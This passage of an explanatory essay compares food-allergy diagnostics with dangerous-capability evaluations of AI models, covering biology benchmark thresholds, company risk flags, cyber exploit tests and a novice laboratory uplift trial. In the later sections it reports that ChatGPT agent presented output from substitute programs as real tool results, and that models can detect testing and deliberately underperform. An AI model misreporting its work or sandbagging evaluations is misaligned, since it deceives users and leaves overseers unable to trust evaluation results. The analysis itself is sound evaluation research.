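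IgG4, another class of antibody, may also protect some tolerant children. It can bind to a food protein without triggering mast cells. *IgG4 inhibits peanut-induced basophil and mast cell activation in peanut-tolerant children* suggests that IgG4 may interfere with IgE in children who would otherwise be expected to react. Santos and Brough add that tolerant children have more IgG4 relative to IgE, even though most of those studied had never knowingly eaten peanut. But the evidence is mixed. Wong and Santos cite a study of egg in which allergic children had more IgG4 than tolerant ones, and note that IgG4 may accompany tolerance without causing it.

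### Cells and doses

In about 10–15% of people, basophils in a test tube do not respond to IgE at all, although they respond to other triggers. Santos, Douiri and colleagues (2014), in *Basophil activation test discriminates between allergy and tolerance in peanut-sensitized children*, found such non-responding basophils in 11 of 61 children who could eat peanut and in only one of 43 who were allergic. This may partly explain why some sensitised people do not react, but non-responding basophils were at least as common in children with no peanut IgE, who would not react anyway.

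Neeland, Andorf and colleagues (2020), in *Mass cytometry reveals cellular fingerprint associated with IgE+ peanut tolerance and allergy*, looked at other immune cells in 12 allergic and 12 tolerant one-year-olds from the HealthNuts study. The allergic infants had more than twice as many peanut-responsive T cells as the tolerant infants. The researchers described the two groups' peanut IgE levels as comparable, but the median was nearly four times as high in the allergic group, and the study was too small to show whether that difference was real.

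A person may also not have eaten enough to react. In the 2014 basophil study, older children who took the full challenge ate up to 9.35 g of peanut protein, or about 37 peanuts, so passing it was good evidence of tolerance. The amount a person can eat without reacting also changes, and Wong and Santos list infections, lost sleep, hard exercise and menstruation among the things that can lower it.

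### Cofactors and lipid transfer protein

The best-known reactions that depend on a cofactor, such as exercise or alcohol, involve lipid transfer proteins. These are small plant proteins that survive cooking and digestion. Doctors usually test for one called Pru p 3, which is abundant in peach skin.

Skypala, Olivieri and Scadding (2025), in *Characterising Lipid Transfer Protein Allergy in UK Adults*, reviewed ten years of records from a London allergy clinic. Of 1,642 adults tested for IgE to Pru p 3, 19% were positive. Doctors diagnosed lipid transfer protein allergy in 157 (55%) of the 285 positive patients with complete records. Most of the other 128 had a different food allergy, and only 33 had no identified cause for their symptoms. All 128 had IgE to Pru p 3, but it did not explain their symptoms.

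Of the 157 allergic patients, 72 reported reactions linked to a cofactor. Exercise was the most common (38% of the 157), followed by alcohol (29%) and aspirin or similar painkillers (6%). Twenty-one patients reacted only when a cofactor was present. Such a patient could eat a peach every day without reacting, but have anaphylaxis after eating one before a run.

Only 10% of the patients with other diagnoses reported cofactors. That comparison is partly circular, because the doctors had taken cofactors into account when deciding who had the allergy.

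*Allergy to Lipid Transfer Protein or Hypersensitivity to Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs?* explains how painkillers such as aspirin might have this effect. They reduce the substances that protect the gut lining, which lets more allergen through, and they may also act directly on mast cells and basophils.

The same clinic looked for a test that would separate the two groups. Olivieri, Scadding and Skypala (2025), in *The diagnosis of lipid transfer protein allergy*, found that the best one was the level of Pru p 3 IgE divided by total IgE. In a randomly chosen pair of one allergic and one non-allergic patient, this ratio would be higher in the allergic patient about 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the Pru p 3 level alone. At the best cut-off, the ratio had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 84%. Its advantage over the Pru p 3 level alone fits the finding in peanut-allergic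 children that other IgE can crowd out the IgE that matters.

Those figures probably make the test look slightly better than it is. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same patients they tested it on, and none of the diagnoses was based on a food challenge. Olivieri and colleagues point out that a challenge works badly here anyway, because the amount of the protein varies between pieces of fruit and nobody has established how much it takes to cause a reaction.

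### Looking for one protein

A component test measures IgE to a single protein instead of to everything in the food. This removes most of the positives caused by pollen and sugar chains.

| Blood test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Peanut, whole extract | 81% | 83% |
| Peanut, Ara h 2 only | 82% | 92% |
| Hazelnut, whole extract | 79% | 62% |
| Hazelnut, Cor a 14 only | 73% | 95% |
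| Cashew, whole extract | 94% | 64% |
| Cashew, Ana o 3 only | 96% | 94% |
| Cow's milk, whole extract | 82% | 92% |
| Cow's milk, casein only | 67% | 93% |

Among 100 people who can eat hazelnuts, the whole-extract test would wrongly flag 38 and the Cor a 14 test only five. But the Cor a 14 test would miss 27 of every 100 allergic people, compared with 21 for the extract test. For cow's milk, testing for casein alone has almost no advantage, because the extract test already has high specificity and the casein test misses many more allergic patients.

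A component test can also miss an allergy because it measures IgE to the wrong protein. Some people with peanut allergy have IgE to Ara h 6 but not to Ara h 2, and in Spain and Italy a lipid transfer protein may be the usual cause. Santos and colleagues therefore recommend using the component test alongside a skin test or a test for IgE to the whole extract.

Single studies can make these tests look better than they are. *IgE, but not IgG4, antibodies to Ara h 2 distinguish peanut allergy* (2012) reports a sensitivity of 99.1% and a specificity of 98.3% for Ara h 2 in children from Chicago, well above the pooled figures. This is probably partly because the researchers picked the cut-off that worked best for those children, as with the Pru p 3 ratio.

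### Testing living cells

The basophil activation test checks whether the patient's cells respond to the food. In the 2014 study, technicians mixed fresh blood with peanut extract at a range of strengths and kept it at body temperature for half an hour. When a basophil releases its contents, a marker called CD63 appears on its surface, and a machine measures the share of basophils that carry it. A second sample contains a substance that should activate any basophil through its IgE, much like the positive control in a skin test. If the basophils in that sample don't respond, the peanut result can't be interpreted.

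In the first 92 children, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 96%. In 65 new children, with the same cut-off, sensitivity fell to 83% and specificity was 100%. The guideline's pooled estimates for peanut are 84% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Alexandra Santos led both the 2014 study and the guideline, and co-wrote several of the reviews that favour the test, so results from other groups are especially useful. In the studies that Santos and Brough list, specificity ranged from 77% to 100%.

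The basophil test is most useful when simpler tests leave the answer unclear. In the 2014 study, this was the case for 44 children, eight of whom turned out to be allergic. Three specialists who reviewed the children's histories and other test results each got between 26% and 36% of them right, and mostly could not decide without a food challenge. The basophil test was right about 36 children and wrong about three, and the other five had cells that did not respond. Calling all 44 children tolerant would also have been right 36 times, but would have missed all eight allergic children, whereas the basophil test missed one.

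Using the basophil test as a second step could also avoid many food challenges. With skin and blood tests together, 36 of the study's 104 children would have needed a challenge, and one of the rest would have been misdiagnosed. With a skin test followed by a basophil test for unclear results, only one child would have needed a challenge, but five would have been misdiagnosed.

The basophil activation test needs fresh blood. A mast cell activation test avoids this problem by adding the patient's stored plasma to laboratory-grown mast cells. It also works for people whose basophils do not respond, although Foong, Dantzer and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Diagnostic Accuracy in Food Allergy*, rate it as less sensitive than the basophil test.

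Component and basophil tests both improve on whole-extract IgE by measuring something closer to the reaction. Whole-extract IgE shows that antibodies bind to something in peanut. Ara h 2 IgE shows that they bind to a protein that commonly causes reactions, and a basophil test shows that cells respond. But a test closer to the reaction is not necessarily more accurate. For peanut, the Ara h 2 and basophil tests have about the same pooled specificity, even though only the basophil test uses living cells.

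### Why a second positive adds less than it seems to

Treating two positive tests as independent evidence can overstate the chance of allergy. In the earlier calculation, a positive skin test raised a one-year-old's chance of peanut allergy from 3% to about 16%. A positive whole-extract blood test would raise it further, to about 47%, if it were independent of the skin test.

The blood test is not independent of the skin test, because both detect the same IgE. If birch antibodies caused the wheal, they will probably make the blood test positive too. The second result then nearly repeats the first, and the true chance is probably between 16% and 47%. A basophil test adds more because it also depends on how well the antibodies and cells work, but it still partly reflects how much IgE the child has.

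Doctors also tend to order a second test only when the first is unclear, which changes the group they are testing. Across the whole 2014 study, the median peanut IgE was 14.5 kU/L in the allergic children and 0.81 in the sensitised but tolerant ones. The children with very high levels already had a diagnosis, and among the 44 unclear cases the medians were 0.94 and 0.81, so the blood test no longer separated the groups. An accuracy figure from all patients therefore may not apply to those who get a second test.

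### Test size and severity

Wheal size and IgE level are poor predictors of how severe a reaction will be, and component tests may be no better. In the Chicago study, none of the antibody tests distinguished the 53 children with a history of anaphylaxis from the 55 with milder peanut allergy. Wong and Santos note that someone with little IgE can still have a severe reaction if the IgE binds tightly.

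Wheal size does seem weakly linked to severity across large groups. Foong and colleagues cite a study in which children with bigger peanut wheals were slightly more likely to have anaphylaxis during a challenge, while being a teenager tripled the risk. The basophil test looks more promising. The review cites 100% sensitivity and 97% specificity for identifying severe reactions, but those figures come from supervised challenges. Someone who eats a whole dessert at a party after drinking and dancing could have a much worse reaction than the test indicated.

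### Possible counterparts in AI

Most of these mechanisms have a rough counterpart in dangerous-capability evaluations. The comparisons below are analogies, so evidence from allergy cannot show how common these counterparts are in AI.

| Why a sensitised person may not react | Possible AI counterpart | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| The IgE is really against pollen | A related but harmless skill earns the score | Score separately the questions that need the dangerous skill |
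| The IgE binds sugar chains and cannot set off cells | The model has memorised the answers | Rewrite the questions |
| The IgE binds weakly or to few proteins | The model helps with some steps but not the whole task | Test the task from start to finish |
| Other IgE takes up the space on the cells | None | |
| IgG4 blocks the allergen | Filters block dangerous requests | Test with and without the filters |
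| The cells respond poorly | The user cannot act on the advice | Run trials with users of different skill |
| The dose is small | The user makes only a few attempts | Allow more time and more attempts |
| No cofactor is present | The model lacks a tool it would need | Add the tool |

The first two rows probably carry over best. If a model scores well on a virology quiz because it knows textbook biology or has seen the questions before, the score is weak evidence of danger no matter who uses the model. A developer could check for this with something like a component test, using only questions that someone with general knowledge would get wrong.

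Partial ability is harder to judge. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gives correct help with each one 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes all ten only 35% of the time, so a high score on separate questions could overstate what it can do. But a person using the model can retry a failed step or look up the answer elsewhere. Nothing comparable makes up for a peanut protein's failure to link two antibodies.

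IgE to grass can make a child's peanut IgE less effective by crowding it on mast cells. Models have no equivalent, since learning more about gardening does not make a model worse at chemistry. A ratio like the one the London clinic used for Pru p 3, with a model's dangerous-capability score divided by its general score, would therefore make no sense as a measure of risk.

The last four rows are less reassuring for AI than for allergy. A patient whose basophils respond poorly and who never drinks has that protection every time she eats a peach. The developer of a public model has to worry about the few users with the skill, patience and tools to do harm. Those users may also look for ways around a filter, and new tools may appear after the evaluation. A failed attempt by an average user is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than a passed food challenge.

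The problem with repeated tests applies more directly to dangerous-capability evaluations. Three biology quizzes written from the same textbooks could all give high scores for the same harmless reason, just as a skin test and a blood test can both detect birch antibodies. A developer would probably learn more by following one quiz with a different kind of test, such as an uplift trial on a safe laboratory task.

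## What a flagged dangerous-capability result rests on

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it put the model in its "High" category for biological and chemical risk, which is for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. OpenAI relied mainly on four written tests, along with probing by experts and earlier laboratory studies. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, describes each test in enough detail for readers to follow how test scores lead to a flag.

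### Four biology tests and their warning lines

OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main things stopping most people from making a biological weapon is a lack of laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and rarely write down. All four tests therefore ask about practical laboratory problems.

| Test | Questions | Warning line | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
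|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 on virology experiments, some with images | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 on errors planted in published procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 on know-how that is obscure outside the field | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 on errors in unpublished procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The warning lines are based on the scores of experts who took the same tests. For three of the tests, OpenAI set the line at roughly the 80th percentile, a score higher than those of about four in five experts. The groups of experts were small. Only 12 scientists took TroubleshootingBench, so the scores of two or three people largely determined its line.

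OpenAI set the threshold for the tacit knowledge test differently, by scoring the experts' most common answer to each question as if one person had given them all. This produced a threshold of 80%. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63% on this test. If OpenAI had used the 80th percentile here too, Astra's ordinary score would have reached the threshold. With the threshold at 80%, Astra crosses it only if its refusals count as correct.

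OpenAI counts refusals this way because it trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, and a model may know the answer to a question it refuses. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused or sidestepped another 16. It needed 48 to reach the line, so it would have had to know the answers to ten of those 16. That seems likely, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, although the questions it refused may have been harder.

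Under this scoring, training a model to refuse more questions raises its danger score. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training rather than to greater ability. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, leaves refused questions out of its scores. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's own run of the virology test, between OpenAI's two figures.

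Astra crossed three of the four lines, and OpenAI concluded that it should "thus be precautionarily treated as High". But OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and it may retire both. It also says that further laboratory studies could change the conclusion.

Other kinds of evidence have no warning threshold. In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps alone. SecureBio asked Astra to rebuild published biological AI models from their papers, and a version without refusal training reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for OpenAI's previous model. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model and judge how much it would help an attacker. Seven biosecurity experts spent three to five hours each with ChatGPT agent in 2025 and rated its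 success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10.

Someone then has to judge what the evidence shows. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews it and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Reading a skin test takes much less judgement, because anyone with a ruler can check whether a wheal is 3 mm wide.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

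The virology questions in OpenAI's set come from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, probably the best-known test of this kind. Each question describes a detailed laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, because four statements have 16 possible true-or-false combinations and ten have 1,024.

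Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, aiming for problems whose answers are not on the internet. Thirty-six virologists who answered questions from their own specialities, with internet access, averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, outscored 94% of them. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest flagship scored about 61%.

The scoring rule makes the gap between 22% and 61% look wider than it is. If every question had five statements and errors were independent, someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time would get all five right on 22% of questions, and someone with 91% accuracy would do so on 61%. That is still a big difference, but it is closer to the difference between good and very good performance than it first appears.

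A high score could also come from spotting patterns in how the statements are written. SecureBio made a second version of the test that is harder to pass with such shortcuts, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both. This is fairly good evidence that the model knows the virology. The Virology Capabilities Test is more like an allergy test for Ara h 2 than one for whole peanut extract, because it covers knowledge that would matter in practice rather than biology in general.

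But it is still a written test, and a model that scores 61% has only answered questions, while a virologist who scores 22% can also grow a virus in a laboratory. The comparison with experts shows that the model could often give better written advice than a virologist, at least on questions like these, but the test doesn't measure whether a beginner could use that advice.

### "Could not rule out"

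Companies have often flagged a model without concluding that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. ASL-3 is for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections included programs that detect and block weapons-related content in conversations, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights.

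Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stronger protections. Its policy required them if a model had reached the threshold, or if the company had not established that the model was sufficiently far below it. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" for Opus 4. Anthropic kept open the option of removing the protections if later tests cleared the model.

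The tests still distinguished between models. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. Anthropic also released Claude Sonnet 4, the companion to Opus 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 protections.

OpenAI's first High classification for biology came two months later, with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI wrote that "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. On the virology test, the agent did no better than earlier models. On ProtocolQA and the tacit knowledge test, it scored below the cutoffs OpenAI later used for Astra. A series of small improvements persuaded OpenAI to classify the agent as High. Its earlier models had already been close to High, and it reasoned that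 several steps could together take a model over the threshold even if each looked minor.

A finding that nobody can rule out danger is different from a positive allergy test. A wheal shows that the child's skin has working IgE to the food, even if the child can eat it safely. The finding about the model may come from something in the model or from tests too weak to settle the question. The closer parallel is an infant who refuses to finish a food challenge. The Melbourne hospital counted an unfinished challenge as no result. Under Anthropic's rule, it would have told the parents to keep the infant off peanut until someone could show that it was safe.

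Treating unsettled results as positive also changes how much a flag should raise anyone's estimate of the danger. Take an invented set of 20 models, ten of which can help a novice build a weapon and ten of which cannot:

| Result of testing | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous | 6 | 1 |
| Unsettled | 3 | 4 |
| Clearly harmless | 1 | 5 |

A clear positive is six times as common among the dangerous models as among the harmless ones, the same likelihood ratio as the peanut skin test. If the company also flags the unsettled models, it flags nine of the ten dangerous models and five of the ten harmless ones, and the ratio falls to 1.8. If a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless before testing, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous drops from 86% to 64%, but the company misses one dangerous model instead of four.

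So a flag of this kind may be a sensible decision and still be weak evidence that the model has a dangerous capability. That evidence gets weaker as the tests get worse, because vague tests leave the question unsettled for more models.

People also learn less from a flag once nearly every new model gets one. OpenAI put its GPT-5 reasoning model in the High category for biology, as it had with ChatGPT agent. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in a new family as High, including the fastest and cheapest. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that both GPT-6.2 models received the same rating in November. These ratings may be correct, since newer models are generally more capable. But someone who hears that a new OpenAI model is High for biology learns little about how it differs from the previous one.

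### Testing the ability itself

OpenAI first flagged GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities because it "could not rule out" that the model reached Critical, its highest cybersecurity category. After several more weeks of testing, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets without human help when given only a general goal.

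One of the tests was ExploitBench, which gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. The test checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes, which earns full marks. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and the score combines the milestones it reached across them. A model that succeeded on half its attempts would succeed at least once in five about 97% of the time. This scoring is reasonable because an attacker can also try again.

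Astra scored 100%, even at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, but some of that score may have come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different flaw from a later year and used it to break in. This is similar to a positive allergy test caused by the wrong antibody. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still took control far more often than the previous model, and it found and used two zero-days.

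OpenAI's experts then had Astra try to attack a real browser and the core of a real operating system in a laboratory. They supervised the runs for safety but gave it no ideas or directions. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts discovered that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in less than 12 hours.

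This is much closer to a food challenge than to a skin test, because Astra did what the threshold describes. The test was possible because a company can attack its own copy of a browser without hurting anyone. There is no similarly safe way to test a biological attack, which probably explains much of why biology flags have stayed at "could not rule out" for so long.

The evidence for the word "many" in OpenAI's definition is less complete, because the experts worked on only two kinds of target. The security company Irregular tested Astra on a wider range of real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model. Its successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

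Differences in the test conditions may explain some of this disagreement. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 copies of itself working together, while Irregular ran its tests without the public internet. The results are strong evidence that Astra can break into some well-protected software by itself, but weaker evidence about how many such systems it could break into.

### The case that flags overstate the danger

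Ho and Berg work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In June 2025, shortly after Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, they reviewed what biological risk tests, if any, eight AI companies had run. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

Models were quickly approaching full marks on most public question sets, but it was hard to say what this meant for weapons. ProtocolQA, for example, asks the model to find a mistake planted in a published procedure. Ho and Berg pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. Another common set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, reminded them of a science quiz. They thought the Virology Capabilities Test was considerably more informative than either, but they were still sceptical of using any multiple-choice test to infer that a model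 provides real help.

Many other tests were impossible to assess because the companies had published so little about them. In one of Anthropic's trials, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for "significant additional risk" was five times that, or 125%. The scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic had not published it. Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a full description of a weapons test could help someone build a weapon. Ho and Berg accept this but doubt that it explains every omission, because companies also left out harmless facts such as the range of possible scores.

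STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for chemical and biological tests, addresses this problem. It asks developers to explain how each test relates to a threat, how they marked it, how hard they tried to bring out the model's ability, how human experts scored on it, and how the result affected their decision. A developer that withholds a dangerous detail can explain why. The standard cannot make a weak test more valid, but it could let readers tell a weak test from a strong one. OpenAI's description of its four tests for Astra gives much of this information, including the number of experts behind three of the lines.

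Ho and Berg also object that the tests mostly leave out physical work. This includes tacit manual skills, such as knowing how hard to press when spreading cells on a plate, and getting access to a suitable laboratory, which is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. They consider neither omission decisive, because virologists do not seem to treat manual skills as much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

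The experts who tried ChatGPT agent in 2025 had similar doubts about beginners. They thought it could greatly speed up the work of graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience, perhaps compressing days of reading into minutes. But an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgement, because the model got some details wrong in ways that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. SecureBio also reported that when the agent couldn't get a protein-design tool to run, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's real results, which an expert might notice but a novice probably would not.

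Ho and Berg conclude that the tests "do not provide strong evidence that LLMs can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons" (LLMs are large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots). They still think Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3, because the tests could not rule out the danger either. These conclusions are compatible because deciding what to do when tests show little is a separate question from what the tests show.

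Parts of their review, now a year and a half old, are out of date. Models' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have risen from about twice the expert average to nearly three times it, and companies have begun running studies in real laboratories. But the objection about physical work still applies to the written tests, and three of the four biology tests for Astra were already in use when OpenAI assessed ChatGPT agent.

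### The case that scores understate ability

OpenAI treats its test scores as lower bounds on what a model can do. Someone determined to misuse a model can spend months finding out what works, while outside testers often have only days. SecureBio, for example, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its first findings on 30 October.

Small technical faults can also lower a score. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent in 2025, the product's behaviour seemed to change. It had been running long series of searches and calculations, but it began answering after one short burst of reasoning, typically about 15 seconds. It then did worse on some questions than o3, an older model. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that giving a model a browser and a computer made it worse at biology.

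New tools, such as specialised biology software, can make a model more useful after testing ends. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and deliberately do worse.

Better elicitation does not always raise the score, though. In one of OpenAI's tests of advanced biological design, Astra had to predict how mutations change a human protein. The ordinary model scored 0.40 and a version trained not to refuse scored 0.35, so refusals evidently did not limit Astra's score on that task.

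These errors don't necessarily cancel out the ones Ho and Berg describe. Weak elicitation affects the inference from a test score to what the model can do, while missing physical obstacles affect the inference from that capability to what an amateur could achieve with the model. A model could easily be more capable in virology than its score suggests and still be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

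Some models also have no flag because nobody has published a test of them. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biological risk evaluations from four of the eight companies they looked at (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek). The lack of a flag on a model from one of those companies was closer to a missing skin test than to a negative one.

### What cheap tests can rule out

SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* is a reply to people who dismiss capability tests because the tests do not measure real obstacles. It ranks the evidence about AI and biological weapons in four tiers, from least to most convincing: arguments from general principles, capability tests, uplift trials in real laboratories, and actual attacks or near misses. Evidence in the higher tiers is also slower and more expensive to get, and nobody wants to wait for an attack or near miss.

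Creating a question set costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. A laboratory trial large enough to be informative costs millions. SecureBio thinks researchers might manage one such trial a year, but companies release new models every few months. SecureBio compares capability tests to the test-tube experiments that drug researchers run after they have a theory about how a drug works and before they try it in patients.

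SecureBio concedes most of the critics' points. Answers can leak into a model's training data, companies may be tempted to train models to do badly on a test that triggers regulation, and the connection between scores and real harm is "poorly understood". But it argues that the tests are useful for ruling danger out. If testers have tried hard to bring out a model's ability and the model still lacks some necessary knowledge, it probably can't pass that knowledge on to an attacker. SecureBio designs and runs such tests, so it has an interest in this argument, but the reasoning seems right. Similarly, the skin tests in HealthNuts were much better at ruling out allergy in infants than at identifying it.

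A test can rule out a dangerous capability only when a model fails it. The best models have scored far above the expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test since 2025. SecureBio thinks written tests of whether a model can help novices are most useful for ruling out that ability, but they can therefore no longer do this for the most capable models. They may still rule it out for smaller models.

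For the most advanced models, ruling out now happens mainly at OpenAI's next threshold for biology. A model is Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do the whole job itself. OpenAI gave Astra four tests for this, each a prediction task with a known answer from laboratory experiments:

| Prediction task | Warning line | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
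| How well altered virus shells package | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which animals' cells a bat coronavirus can enter | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus of bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra did not reach the threshold on any task. Three of the tasks use unpublished data, so it could not have memorised their answers. On the first task, it did no better than the previous model. OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical for biology.

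The thresholds are the weak point, because no group of experts took these tests to provide a baseline. For the three newer tasks, OpenAI calls setting a threshold "difficult" and chose provisional figures after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. If the right threshold for virus shells were 0.50 instead of 0.60, Astra would have crossed it. None of the four tasks requires the model to design anything dangerous, so a low score is only indirect evidence about whether it could do so.

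Expert probing adds some support. Two leading pandemic scientists tried to get new threat ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological safeguards removed, and found that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so the result is weaker evidence of what an expert could get from the model. OpenAI also had another group test how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could run alone, but has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

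SecureBio's longer-term proposal is to work out which cheap tests track how much a model helps people in practice. Vaccine researchers similarly use antibody levels to estimate protection without waiting for people to fall ill. If volunteers in a laboratory trial kept failing at one step because the model gave them bad advice, researchers could write benchmark questions about that step and test the next model on them. If higher scores on those questions went along with better results in later trials, a developer could estimate a new model's usefulness in days. Finding such questions would require detailed trial records of where people got stuck and what the model told them.

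## Controlled trials of whether AI helps people do the task

The nearest AI equivalent of an oral food challenge is an uplift trial on a safe stand-in task. Early trials involved only planning. In 2024 OpenAI and the research organisation RAND each tested whether a chatbot helped people plan a biological attack, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that neither found a statistically significant advantage over the internet alone. Since then, researchers have tested beginners in real laboratories.

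### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research non-profit, gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt the kinds of work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest trial of its kind.

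Most of the participants were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. At the start these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all without the usual safety filters. Staff blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search results. They also blocked email and messaging apps so that nobody could ask an expert for help.

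Participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, followed by 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They received no instruction in laboratory work apart from safety rules. For each task, they were told only the goal and had to work out what to request from a stock list that included things they didn't need. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

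The five tasks were micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Hong and colleagues treated the middle three as the core of the workflow. The virus was low-risk and could not multiply by itself, and Active Site notes that biologists generally consider it simpler to make than influenza.

| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
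|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people completed all three with AI and five did so without it, so AI gave no detectable benefit on that measure.

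The strongest evidence of a benefit is in cell culture. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would appear about 6% of the time. But the researchers tested four tasks separately, and with four independent tasks, the chance of at least one such gap is about 22%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% with AI against 62.5% without) and statistically significant. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner.

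Hong and colleagues then looked at partial progress, dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is much weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because someone who gets stuck early in a task also misses every later step. A statistical model that treated each task as a single sequence of steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

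After seeing the results, the researchers also pooled the five tasks in one model, so that tasks with many successes could inform the estimate for tasks with few. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, a modest improvement. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that, under the model, the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range. So AI may have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed, or it may have more than doubled their chance of success.

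### Too few successes to settle much

The trial was less likely to detect a benefit than its designers intended. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In groups of this size, that would be about 14 successes against 31, a difference the trial would detect about 90% of the time. Only nine people across both groups completed the tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had more successes than the internet group.

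Hong and colleagues later calculated how likely the trial was to detect an effect of AI, given how few novices could do the core work with the internet alone. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant difference, so a null result would still have been the most likely outcome. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

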